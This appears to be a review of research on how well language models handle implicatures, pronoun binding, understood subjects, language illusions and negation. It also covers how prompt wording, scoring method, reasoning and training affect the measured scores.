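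Accuracy on indirect replies rose from 58% for base GPT-3 to 87% for GPT-4 with examples and written reasoning. GPT-4 may be better at working out what speakers mean, or it may have learned which answers usually go with which remarks. A model could learn from ordinary text that "I have to work" normally means no, without inferring why the speaker said it.

One way to separate these explanations is to remove the remark. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues showed the models only the interpretation, such as "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax", and asked whether it was true given their prior knowledge. These are the acceptance rates with and without the conversation:

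| Model | "Some": with | without | Dialogues: with | without | Phone calls: with | without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 83% | 96% | 81% | 44% | 44% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89% | 93% | 76% | 50% | 44% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 32B Thinking | 93% | 96% | 77% | 76% | 42% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 100% | 77% | 88% | 60% | 64% |

All four models scored at least as well on "some" without the speaker's words, so their high scores are not evidence that they reason about speakers. They may have learned to associate "some" with "not all", or learned that few things are true of all places. With the conversation included, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 37 points higher on the dialogues and 24 points higher on the phone calls, so prior knowledge cannot explain its whole score. Llama 3.3 70B did better without the conversation, which suggests that its score reflects plausible guesses or a tendency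 to answer "true".

Training can also change how a model interprets "some". In another experiment, Kou and colleagues measured models' immediate answers at successive stages of training. The base version of OLMo-3 inferred "not all" in 76% of cases, but this fell to 40% after training on examples of written reasoning. In a Qwen model that had also learned from such examples, the rate rose from 41% to 86%. The inference from "some" to "not all" therefore looks more like a habit that training can adjust than a stable ability to reason about speakers, although training could also affect how a model applies such an ability.

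Cancellation is a useful test for indirect remarks, as when somebody says that a friend needed help and then adds that the friend must have finished by now. It is less useful for "some", because a follow-up such as "they all do that now" contradicts "not all", so a model can reject "not all" without having worked out the implicature.

A more direct test would keep "Some students passed" the same and vary whether the teacher has marked every paper, or whether somebody asked about "any" or "all" of the students. A model that relied on a fixed association between "some" and "not all" would give the same answer each time, whereas people's answers should change. Kou and colleagues have released 50 scenarios about what a speaker knows, which could be used for this test if people answered them too.

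## Pronouns, understood subjects and grammatical illusions

Readers differ over how strongly "some" suggests "not all", but nearly everyone agrees that "Mike hates him" does not mean that Mike hates himself, because grammar rules that reading out. Grammar also determines that Mary is the one who is supposed to leave in "Mary promised John to leave". A model has to use the structure of such sentences to get them right, because the nearest suitable noun is often the wrong one.

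### The binding principles

Linguists call the link between a pronoun and the noun it refers to binding. Noam Chomsky's 1981 account of it has three principles, which in simplified form are:

- **Principle A:** "himself" must refer to somebody within its own clause. In "John thinks that Mike hates himself", Mike hates Mike.
- **Principle B:** "him" must not refer to the subject of its own clause. In "John thinks that Mike hates him", Mike hates John or some other man.
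- **Principle C:** a name cannot take its reference from a pronoun above it in the sentence's structure. "He hates John" cannot mean that John hates himself.

Whether a pronoun can refer to a noun depends on the structure of the sentence, not on the distance between them. In "The book about Fred surprised him", "him" can refer to Fred, even though Fred is the nearest noun, because the subject of the clause is the book.

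Text contains little direct evidence for these rules. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that sentences are extremely rare if they combine a word like "herself" with several nouns it might refer to, including nouns the grammar rules out. Children still come close to adult accuracy on Principle A by about age six.

### Reading "him" word by word

Davis (2022), in *Incremental Processing of Principle B*, compared language models with people reading "him". The comparison builds on experiments such as one from 2014 by Wing-Yee Chow and colleagues, which used sets of four sentences:

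| Sentence | Gender of the allowed noun | Gender of the excluded noun |
|---|---|---|
| John thought that Bill liked him. | matches | matches |
| John thought that Mary liked him. | matches | does not match |
| Jane thought that Bill liked him. | does not match | matches |
| Jane thought that Mary liked him. | does not match | does not match |

In most studies, the time readers spend on "him" in the third sentence depends on the first name and not on the second, Bill. Readers therefore seem to apply Principle B at once, rather than first considering every man in the sentence and applying the grammar afterwards. A few studies did find an effect of the excluded noun, possibly from a later stage of reading.

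Davis measured the same thing in models with surprisal. The gender-mismatch effect is the difference between two sentences:

effect = surprisal of "him" in "Fred thought Kathy hated him" − surprisal of "him" in "Mike thought Kevin hated him"

A positive effect means that the model gives "him" a lower probability after a woman's name, so it predicts a pronoun that agrees with the noun. An effect of zero means that the noun makes no difference, which is the human pattern when Principle B rules out that noun as the pronoun's antecedent. For comparison, Davis also tested "his", which can refer to the subject of its own clause.

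The models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters), GPT-J and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. There were 1,000 basic sentences of each type, all with versions that varied the gender of the nouns. With "his", the effect was positive in every position. With "him", all four models showed the same pattern:

| Noun that changes gender | Can "him" refer to it? | Expected from human reading | Models |
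|---|---|---|---|
| Fred, in "Fred worried him" | no | no effect | negative |
| Fred, in "The book about Fred worried him" | yes | positive | positive |
| Mark, in "Bill thinks that Mark hates him" | no | no effect | negative |
| Bill, in "Bill thinks that Mark hates him" | yes | positive | positive |

The models clearly distinguished the allowed positions from the excluded ones. Distance does not explain this, since Fred is the nearest noun in both of the first two examples. But unlike with people, the excluded nouns still affected the models' predictions, which assigned "him" a *higher* probability when the excluded noun was a woman's name.

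### Why a correct predictor would do the same

Davis explains the negative effect with an imaginary set of sentences in which Bill adores men and women equally often. When the person he adores is male, "him" is twice as common as "himself". Then 50% of the sentences read "Bill adores her", 33% "Bill adores him" and 17% "Bill adores himself". As a side effect, Principle B has made pronouns of the opposite gender more common after "Bill adores".

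After "Mary adores", the shares are reversed, so "him" has a probability of 1/2 and a surprisal of 1 bit, compared with 1/3 and about 1.58 bits after "Bill adores". The gender-mismatch effect is therefore about −0.58 bits, even though every speaker in this example obeys Principle B.

Davis checked this against the Pile, the collection of text on which GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained. Pronouns there did tend to differ in gender from the nouns in excluded positions, most strongly when the sentence contained only one possible noun. The effect also generally grew with model size, which Davis attributes to overfitting, where larger models memorise more of their training text. But a model would show the effect without memorisation if it estimated the probabilities correctly, and larger models usually do that better.

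The negative effect is therefore poor evidence that the models misunderstand "him". Davis acknowledges that none of the tests checks whom the models take the pronoun to refer to. But the results support Davis's broader conclusion that some features of human reading do not follow from the statistics of text. A reader who relied only on those statistics would also find "him" slightly easier to read after "Mary adores", but people apparently don't.

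### When the pronoun comes first

A pronoun can also come before the noun it refers to. "Him" can refer to Nicholas in "While an employee baked him some cookies, Nicholas chatted with Mark", but not in "While baking him some cookies, Nicholas chatted with Mark", because there Nicholas is the one baking. In a 2021 study by Dave Kush and Brian Dillon, readers slowed down when the gender of the main clause's subject didn't match the pronoun, but only in the first kind of sentence.

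Davis ran 24 of their items with ten names in each. All four models expected a subject of matching gender where the grammar allowed the link. Where the grammar ruled out the link, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo still expected a matching subject, while GPT-J and text-davinci-002, like people, showed no significant effect. The influence of the excluded link shrank as models grew, so size may well have helped, but a test with 24 items could also miss a small effect.

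Even where the models predicted an effect in the right direction, they got its size wrong. Davis converted surprisal into milliseconds using people's reading times on unrelated sentences from the same experiment. A subject of the wrong gender slowed readers by 63 milliseconds, while the model-based estimates were 5.7 milliseconds for GPT-Neo and 4.7 for GPT-J.

### A Chinese reflexive with a longer reach

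Principle A does not hold for every language. The Mandarin word *ziji* ("self") can refer to a noun outside its own clause, so "Jack knew that Mary trusted *ziji*" can mean that Mary trusted either Jack or herself. Other features of the sentence can leave only one reading. For example, replacing "Mary" with "I" rules out Jack, and replacing "trusted" with a verb like "flattered" rules out Mary.

Yang (2025), in *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface*, tested 21 models on 240 artificial sentences and 320 natural ones. For comparison, 24 native speakers filled in the missing referents, with three people to a sentence. For the artificial items, each model compared two continuations, such as "If Jack knew that Mary trusted *ziji*, then Mary trusted herself" and the same sentence ending in "him". Most were scored by which version they found more probable, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had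 to pick the more natural one from a prompt. These are the shares of correct answers on the artificial sentences, except in the last row:

| What settles the reading | Correct noun | People | BERT (Chinese) | GPT-2 (1.5B) | CPM-Generate | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nearer noun is "I" | nearer | 92.5% | 22.5% | 90% | 100% | 27.5% |
| Verb like "reflect on" | nearer | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% | 65% |
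| Verb like "flatter" | farther | 97.5% | 100% | 0% | 72.5% | 97.5% |
| The nearer noun is a thing | farther | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The nearer noun is not a subject | farther | 87.5% | 37.5% | 60% | 47.5% | 50% |
| Nothing (share choosing the nearer noun) | either | 17.5% | 15% | 60% | 50% | 35% |

GPT-2 scored 100% on one kind of verb and 0% on the other because it nearly always chose the nearer noun. BERT usually chose the farther one. Both models switched to the other noun when their usual choice was a thing. BERT-type models still passed when Yang swapped the two nouns, so they had learned that *ziji* refers to living beings. The verb's implications had much less influence on which noun the models chose.

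The last row helps to interpret the first, because the two sets of sentences differ mainly in the word "I". With that word, people chose the nearer noun 75 points more often, CPM-Generate 50 points more often and GPT-2 30 points more often. GPT-4o chose it 7.5 points less often, so it showed no sign of applying the rule.

On the natural sentences, however, GPT-4o averaged 99%, the same as people, compared with about 68% on the artificial ones. Yang suspects that the natural sentences were in its training data, since most come from literature. Yang also changed the test, because the if-then frame sounded awkward with long sentences. The models instead chose between versions of each sentence with *ziji* replaced by "himself", "herself" or "myself", which may be easier than judging what follows from a sentence. The order of the options also strongly affected both GPT models' answers, and Yang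 advises caution with their scores.

A similar study in Turkish has a more basic problem. *Clause-Internal or Clause-External?* (Karakaş, 2026) used 100 sentences like "Ali saw that Fatma watched self", where "self" can mean either person. The two options were "Ali watched" and "Fatma watched". OpenAI's o1-mini chose the nearer noun, here Fatma, in 48% of cases, and Trendyol-LLM, a Turkish adaptation of LLaMA 2, did so in 71%. But Fatma does the watching on both readings, so choosing her doesn't show whom the model took "self" to be.

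### Who leaves: "told" and "promised"

Some verbs have a subject that is understood but not stated. In "Mary told John to leave", the understood subject of "leave" is John. Linguists call this object control, because John is the object of "told". "Mary promised John to leave" is an example of subject control, because the understood subject of "leave" is Mary, who is the subject of "promised".

Children between about five and ten often get "promised" wrong and think that John will leave. In 1969, Carol Chomsky proposed that they choose the nearest noun. Michael Maratsos tested this in 1974 with sentences like "Joe was told by Cole to call". Children correctly chose Joe, although Cole is nearer, so they seem to choose the person being addressed. The two strategies, and a third that simply takes the first name, make different errors:

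| Sentence | Who is to call? | First name | Nearest name | Person addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cole told Joe to call. | Joe | wrong | right | right |
| Joe was told by Cole to call. | Joe | right | wrong | right |
| Cole promised Joe to call. | Cole | right | wrong | wrong |

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *The Curious Case of Control*, expected models to make the children's error, because object control is far more common in text. In a million sentences of C4, a collection of web pages used for training, they found 10,435 examples of object control and 209 of subject control. They counted nine object-control verbs and only two subject-control verbs ("promise" and "threaten"), but a ratio of 50 to 1 leaves little doubt that object control is more common.

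They gave the models prompts like "Avery told Casey to come. Who came, Casey or Avery?" with no solved examples. The models fell into three groups:

- **GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Jurassic Jumbo** did better on "promised" and "was told by" than on "told", as if they took the first name.
- **T5 and T0**, which had been trained to answer questions, did better on both kinds of "told" sentence, as if they took the person addressed. This is the children's pattern.
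- **GPT-3 and Jurassic Large** did well on both "told" and "promised" but worse on "was told by".

The first group did best on the rarer construction, which a simple frequency effect like the one on adverbs cannot explain. Model size doesn't explain the groups either, since GPT-3 scored 78% on the plain "told" sentences, 29 points more than the similarly sized Jurassic Jumbo. The paper identifies the GPT-3 model only as "Davinci", so it could be the base model or a tuned one.

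In a second experiment, the prompt first stated who told whom, for example "Who was told to come? Casey." As expected, the first group improved on "told" and got worse on the other two. GPT-3's score on "told" rose to 99%, but this may be because the added line nearly states the answer. Its score on "was told by" fell to 0% because it stopped writing before giving any answer.

Casey was told to come, but the sentence does not strictly entail that Casey or anyone else came, so the question goes beyond what the sentence establishes. Because there were only two names to choose from, this probably did little harm, but it would matter in an NLI test.

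### Encoded but not used

A model that answers wrongly may still have the right information in its activations. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) examined this in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, using control sentences in English, Chinese and German. They compared a model's answers with the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the correct noun from the model's activations. They also used the logit lens to see which noun the intermediate layers favoured.

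There are only 48 items, 24 of each kind. The table gives accuracy for the Qwen3 models:

| Model | Format | "Told": answers | "Told": probe | "Promised": answers | "Promised": probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B base | question | 37.5% | 91.7% | 70.8% | 93.1% |
| 0.6B tuned | question | 58.3% | 84.7% | 25.0% | 90.3% |
| 14B tuned | question | 83.3% | 100% | 79.2% | 100% |
| 14B tuned | choice of paraphrase | 95.8% | 100% | 58.3% | 100% |

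Lu and colleagues conclude that models encode who is to leave but default to the nearest noun when they answer. By their account, the error occurs mainly with "promised" and persists in the 14-billion-parameter model.

When asked a question, the small base model did much better on "promised" than on "told", the same first-name pattern that Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found in GPT-Neo. Instruction tuning reversed this pattern. With 24 items in each cell, one answer changes the score by about four percentage points, but a change from 71% to 25% is too large to dismiss as noise.

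The gap in the 14-billion-parameter model also depends on how the question is asked. When the researchers presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, in an appendix, the model got 94% or 96% of the "promised" items right, depending on the format, which leaves almost no gap. Under a third scoring method in the same appendix, it got 50%.

All eight German "promised" sentences use the same verb, *versprach*, so a probe could succeed by learning which verb goes with which noun, even if the model doesn't represent who is to leave. To test this, the researchers trained the probe on all verbs but one and tested it on the one left out. On the "promised" items, the 14-billion-parameter model's probe fell only from 96% to 94% at one layer, but the probes for the six smaller models in the main comparison lost at least 30 points at their best layer. The probe evidence is therefore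 good for the 14-billion-parameter model, the only one whose gap nearly closes when the options are balanced, but weak for the models with larger gaps.

The comparison also favours the probe, because the probe's score comes from its best layer and best combination of words, while the model's score comes from its actual answers. Activation patching did correct some answers. In the two tuned models tested, it worked best about ten layers after the layer where the probe was most accurate. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe had identified changed nothing, so the model may not use the information that a probe can read.

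### Sentences that mislead people

In all these tests, a careful reader's answer is the standard. Some sentences mislead careful readers too. Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, tested three kinds. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied negated questions.)

**The comparative illusion.** "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until one tries to say what it means. It starts by comparing numbers of people, but "I have" gives no second number to compare. Readers tend to interpret it some other way, such as that people have been to Russia more often than the speaker has.

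"No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" literally means that every head injury can be ignored, however trivial it is. It follows the same pattern as "No mountain is too high to be climbed", which means that every mountain can be climbed, however high it is. Yet the sentence about head injuries sounds like sensible medical advice, an effect called the **depth-charge illusion**.

**The negative-polarity illusion.** "Ever" is a negative polarity item, a word that normally needs a negation or something similar, such as "if", in the right part of the sentence. "No hunter who the villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear" is grammatical. "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear" is not, because "no" is inside the clause about the villager. People often miss the error, but only when they read word by word or judge quickly. *Noisy memory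 encoding explains negative polarity illusions* (2026) attributes the mistake to readers' imperfect memory of the words they have just read.

A model is fooled as people are if it finds the illusion more probable than a similar sentence that everyone rejects. For the hunter, the rejected sentence has no negation at all. A model that followed the grammar strictly would find both equally bad. Zhang and colleagues used 32 items for each illusion and two measures, surprisal at a critical word such as "ever" and perplexity, which reflects the average surprisal over the whole sentence. The models fooled on each measure were:

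| Illusion | Surprisal at one word | Perplexity of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | none | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Depth-charge | RoBERTa, GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | none |
| Negative-polarity | BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-3 | none |

The researchers tentatively conclude that illusions of structure fool models more easily than illusions of meaning. Only the surprisal results support this, and the perplexity results suggest the opposite. The models also differed from people, who are not misled when the clause about the villager contains "never" instead of "no". All four models were misled, as measured by surprisal. An earlier "no" or "never" may make "ever" more likely, which would produce the same result without any memory error.

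Resisting an illusion doesn't prove that a model interprets sentences correctly either. Adding "not" to the depth-charge sentence gives "No head injury is too trivial to not be ignored", which literally means that every head injury can be treated. All four models preferred the implausible versions of such sentences to the plausible ones on both measures. The rejected sentences, such as "Some head injury is too trivial to be ignored", are also strange in themselves, which may have raised their surprisal for reasons unrelated to the illusion.

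### Asking what the sentence means

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, questioned people and 31 models directly about what they had read, since probabilities do not show which meaning a model has arrived at. After the sentence about head injuries, they asked "Can you ignore head injuries?", to which the literal answer is yes. People gave the literal answer on 28% of the depth-charge items, compared with 63% for GPT-4.1 and, at low reasoning effort, 64% for o3 and 83% for GPT-5. More reasoning raised o3's score by 8 points and lowered GPT-5's by 1.

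The newer models are evidently fooled less often than people. But people saw each word for less than half a second and had five seconds to answer, and late answers counted as wrong, whereas the models were given the whole sentence at once. The question can also be read as being about real head injuries. And Gemma 3 1B scored 65%, slightly more than GPT-4.1, which suggests that a model can do as well by favoring one answer as by reading the sentence closely.

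The nearest equivalent for the comparative illusion is a test of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model wrote far longer reasoning about sentences like "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did" than about ordinary versions. The model evidently treated the illusion sentences differently from ordinary ones, but we cannot tell from length alone how it interpreted them.

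Amouyal and colleagues also tested garden-path sentences, which readers tend to misread at first and then have to reinterpret. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", "the deer" first looks like the object of "hunted" but is the subject of "ran". When asked whether the man hunted the deer, people gave the expected answer, "no", only 13% of the time on sentences of this type. GPT-5 did so 32% of the time with low reasoning effort and 87% with high.

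The researchers attribute the difficulty to having to discard the first analysis, but their control sentences suggest another cause. The word order of "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" isn't misleading, yet people gave the expected answer to such sentences only 19% of the time. The deer is a reasonable guess for what the man was hunting, but the sentence doesn't specify it, so under strict entailment the correct answer to whether he hunted the deer is neither yes nor no.

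## How far the results carry over to other prompts, scoring methods and models

GPT-5 did much better on garden-path sentences when the researchers let it reason for longer. Several studies have tested the same sentences with different scoring methods, prompt wording or models to measure how much such choices matter.

### Asking for a judgment or reading the probabilities

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing a language model. The direct method compares, for example, the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The other method puts the same words in a prompt with the question "What word is most likely to come next?" and compares the two probabilities again. Both methods would give the same figures for a model that could report its own predictions perfectly.

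| Task | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | A butterfly is a flying insect with four large ... | 384 facts, 222 news items |
| Choose the likelier word | The archer released the arrow / interview. | 395 pairs |
| Judge one sentence at a time | Every child has / have studied. | 735 pairs |
| Choose the better of two sentences | the same pairs, shown together | 735 pairs |

The tests covered three prompts per task on three sizes of Flan-T5 (80 million to 3 billion parameters), text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The direct method nearly always did best. The direct method and prompting also agreed less as the prompt or the task became less like plain word prediction.

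Hu and Levy show the size of the English gaps only in charts. The one pair of scores they print is from Mandarin, where text-davinci-003 scored about 60% by the direct method and 80% with prompts when choosing the better of two sentences. In English, the direct method did better. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English may benefit from the extra Chinese text in the prompt.

The direct method scored higher partly because the comparison favored it. It is bound to do well at predicting the next word, because the models were trained to do that. Its third task was also easier, since it compared two sentences while the prompt required a yes or no for each sentence on its own. A model that answered "yes" to everything would score 50% with the prompt, even if it was always more confident about the grammatical sentence. When Hu and Levy showed both sentences together, the prompted scores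 rose for every model that had been above chance.

Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. This matters for gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 because testers could not see their probabilities. The linguist Roni Katzir argues instead that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because extra time does not help a model correct a mistake as it helps a person. Hu and Levy reply that models can correct their errors when they see solved examples or write out their reasoning. The "text" davinci model did so, going from 9% to 89% on negated questions.

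### Smaller models lose more

Psychologists call the parts of a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure "task demands". For instance, a young child may fail because the question is confusing. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether such demands hurt weaker models more, using 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

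For word prediction and grammar, they compared prompting the model with measuring its probabilities. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared free answers with fixed options. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. With fixed options, the model only had to give the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one.

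Except in word prediction, the gap between the easier and harder formats is the difference in their log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is accuracy. If a small model scores 90% on the easier format and 60% on the harder one, the gap is 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79. A larger model that scores 95% and 90% has a gap of 0.75.

The gap shrank significantly with model size on three of the four tasks, though the result for grammar was barely significant (p = 0.046). It did not shrink on problems like the one about the coat, where larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. In the grammar task, the Pythia and OLMo models scored close to chance with prompts at every size tested, so their gap had little room to shrink. Hu and Frank also tracked one OLMo model through training and found that its abilities appeared earlier with the less demanding format.

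All 13 models were base models with no training in answering questions, so the results are weaker evidence about chat models. But they do affect how to interpret the flat NLI scores of the GPT-neo family. Those models may have been unable to make the inference, or they may have been unable to handle the prompt at any size. Task demands alone cannot explain the NeQA results, however, where larger models scored well below chance.

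### Larger models can do better when asked

A more recent comparison partly reverses the advice to prefer probabilities. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether models understand emphasis. If Mary gave her teacher one book and her friend another, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. The test has 282 such pairs, with emphasis marked in eight ways, such as capitals and italics. The 17 instruction-tuned models come from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and have 600 million to 35 billion parameters.

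All the models scored above chance when Pasternak compared probabilities, and the smaller ones scored higher with this method than with the prompts. But three of the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked to choose between the two sentences. For two of those three, only one of the two similar prompts produced this large improvement.

Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write emphasised words unprompted, so they give any sentence containing one a low probability, which obscures the difference between right and wrong emphasis. Pasternak tested this by replacing the usual markers with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$". Accuracy fell with both methods, but proportionally more with probabilities.

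The same problem could affect tests with odd sentences such as "A robin is not a tree", because a minimal pair controls for oddness only if both versions are equally odd. Cho found that models mostly scored lower on implicatures when measured by probabilities than by prompts, and that the two measures were only weakly correlated, typically 0.10 to 0.25.

Pasternak reports that Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found that prompts slightly outperform probabilities in sufficiently large models, and suggested that the two methods may draw on different knowledge. Pasternak loosely compares the two methods to producing and understanding language. On that view, the two methods can give a model different scores for the same rule, and both scores can be correct.

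### Formatting and agreement

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reviews earlier work on prompt wording, including *Quantifying language models' sensitivity to spurious features in prompt design* (Sclar et al., 2024). That study changed only details like separators and label style, and accuracy shifted by as much as 76 percentage points. A shift that large isn't typical, but it exceeds most of the differences between models in tests of negation.

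In their benchmark, Hasan and colleagues found that content mattered much less than the form of the question. Replacing "party" with "meeting" or another event changed a model's accuracy by 3.4 points on average. Using people's names instead of the letters X and Y changed accuracy by less than 5 points for 23 of the 29 models. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1 7B, which lost up to 34 points, largely because some names made it much more likely to fail to give a clear yes or no.

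Even the averaging method can change a model's score. Gemma 4 12B scored 76.4% when every response had equal weight, but 67.9% when each of the four item types (valid plain, valid negated, invalid plain and invalid negated) had equal weight.

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. Models also favour one answer, but not always the same one. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) cites work by Dentella and colleagues that found a bias towards "yes" in judgments of grammar. *Acquiescence bias in large language models* (Braun, 2025) used 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts and found a bias towards "no" in English.

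*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja et al., 2024) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions. The models generally didn't react to changes in wording the way people do. Training on human ratings made them less sensitive to wording that sways people and more sensitive to changes that should make no difference.

Of the 29 models in Hasan and colleagues' benchmark, 15 leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". Several of the strongest models leaned towards "no", possibly because the answer key for negated invalid items is disputable.

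### Correcting for a favoured answer

If a tester can see the model's probabilities, calibration can remove some of this bias. Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate before use*, estimated the bias by replacing the question with an input with no content, such as "N/A". They then divided the model's probability for each answer to the real question by its probability for the same answer on the input with no content.

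Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 when there is no real question:

| Question | "Yes" before | "No" before | "Yes" after | "No" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N/A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| He owns a dog. Does it follow that he owns a mammal? | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| He owns a mammal. Does it follow that he owns a dog? | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

For the last question, 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875 and 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, which become 0.37 and 0.63 when rescaled to add up to one. The model answered "yes" to both questions before calibration and answers both correctly after it. In effect, calibration raises the threshold for "yes" from 0.50 to 0.80.

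Pasternak's scoring achieves something similar without an empty input. An item counts as correct if

P(yes | good) × P(no | bad) > P(yes | bad) × P(no | good)

where "good" and "bad" are the two sentences. With "yes" at 0.90 for the good sentence and 0.70 for the bad one, the products are 0.27 and 0.07, so the model passes. Hasan and colleagues score the answers themselves, so a model that always answered "yes" could do perfectly on Pasternak's measure and still get a floor of 0. Pasternak's measure shows whether a model can distinguish the cases, and the floor shows what a user would see.

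Calibration cannot help a model that ignores "not", because such a model gives the same probabilities for a question with or without it. Calibrating GPT-3.5 to say "yes" more often on "implausible" might not have helped either, despite its high no-ratio, because all its "yes" answers were wrong.

A later method, by Han Zhou and colleagues (2024), estimates a model's preference for particular labels from its average prediction over a batch of test items. The method would treat correct answers as bias on the "someone" items of Basmov and colleagues, because "entailment" is the correct label for all of them.

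### The same items with and without reasoning

Several studies ran the same items in both conditions. For GPT-5, the columns show low and high reasoning effort:

| Test | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated questions, with solved examples | text-davinci-003 | 80% | 98% |
| Edited passages with negation | text-davinci-002 | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| "If", "might" and "must" | GPT-4 | 83.5% | 88.7% |
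| Rejecting "must be raining" after "must be raining or snowing" | three models not trained to reason | 63% | 90% |
| Questions that strongly presuppose a claim | Qwen 3 8B | 61.6% | 67.3% |
| Garden-path sentences | GPT-5 | 32% | 87% |
| Inferring "not all" from "some" | GPT-5.4 | 89% | 83% |

Reasoning raised every score except the last, where the correct answer depends on an implicature and a literal reading is marked wrong. The gains range from about 5 to 55 points, so no single correction can predict a score with reasoning from the score without it. On Basmov and colleagues' items, written reasoning mostly moved gpt-3.5-turbo's errors from one label to the other.

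The two largest 2026 tests of negation and modals do not compare the same model with reasoning on and off. Yoon and colleagues do not report a reasoning setting for their commercial models, and Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off even in the DeepSeek-R1 models, which were trained to use it. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-R1 32B accepted 65% of the plain invalid inferences, but this score is a poor guide to its performance in normal use.

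### The same items on newer models

Hasan and colleagues' benchmark also allows a comparison of two generations of the same family:

| Questions | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, valid inference | 81% | 97% | 91% | 98% |
| Plain, invalid inference | 45% | 74% | 71% | 98% |
| Negated with "incorrect" or "invalid" | 50% | 78% | 43% | 92% |
| Negated with "not correct" or "not valid" | 29% | 14% | 18% | 37% |

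The newer models did much better on the first three kinds of question. The last row measures progress less reliably, because those questions encourage a model to agree.

Because of these improvements, even recent error rates may not apply to the leading models. The commercial models in the 2026 tests of negation and modals included GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while Pasternak tested only open models. The newest commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were tested only in the study of hearsay. None of these was among the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

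### Leaked items and disputed labels

If test items appear in a model's training text, the model may recall the answers. Hu and Levy guarded against this by using news articles from March 2023, later than the training data of the OpenAI models they tested. Hu and Frank used older public datasets and argued that any leaked items should affect both scoring methods about equally. But memorising a passage could raise the probability of its last word more than it helps the model answer a question about the passage.

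Basmov and colleagues' results show no obvious sign that test items leaked into the models' training data. The researchers built the "someone" items from sentences they collected from web pages and sometimes rewrote, and they took the monotonicity items from a public dataset. The models may have seen some of the web sentences in training, but the pairs and their labels were new. Both GPT-4 snapshots did better on these new pairs than on the valid public ones, although people also found the public ones harder.

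If questions from Yoon and colleagues' test leaked into a model's training data, the model could look worse, because a memorised answer might be harder to drop when "not" appears. But memorisation cannot fully explain the results, because the models also repeated answers about invented people in newly generated worlds. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 61% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 33%.

This test also depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Luna, which checked the questions, took the test and graded every model's answers. The grading looks sound, because Luna agreed with the majority of three human graders on 96% of the judgments in a sample of answers from Gemma 3-12B. The selection of questions is less certain. Luna rejected 17% of the original 126,756 items, mostly because "never" adds a reference to time that the ordinary question lacks. All three human checkers agreed on whether the "not" negated the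 whole question in only 77% of a sample.

Hasan and colleagues checked whether disputed inferences explain their results. When they left out two contested patterns, nine models still had a floor above 0.5, and when they kept only the least disputed patterns, ten did. The answer key for negated invalid items is a more serious problem, and neither check changes it.

### What people would answer

Without human scores, it is hard to tell whether a model has made an error or the question is bad. Basmov and colleagues had people label 100 items of each type, and the answers were unanimous on 91% of them. Hasan and colleagues call a human baseline the natural next step for their benchmark. A dash in the table means the relevant studies did not test that item.

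| Inference | Newest models tested | Did the failure survive rewording? | Did it survive reasoning? | Did people take the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated questions | GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 | unclear, one score for four negative expressions | mostly not in older models, unclear in these | no |
| Entailment with "not" | Qwen3, up to 32B | partly | yes, in a 2022 model | yes |
| Negative prefixes | GPT-4, Llama 3.2 3B | depended on the word | yes, with reasoning supplied | no |
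| Scalar adverbs | GPT-3 (entailment), GPT-4o (plant heights) | depended on the template | – | only for plant heights |
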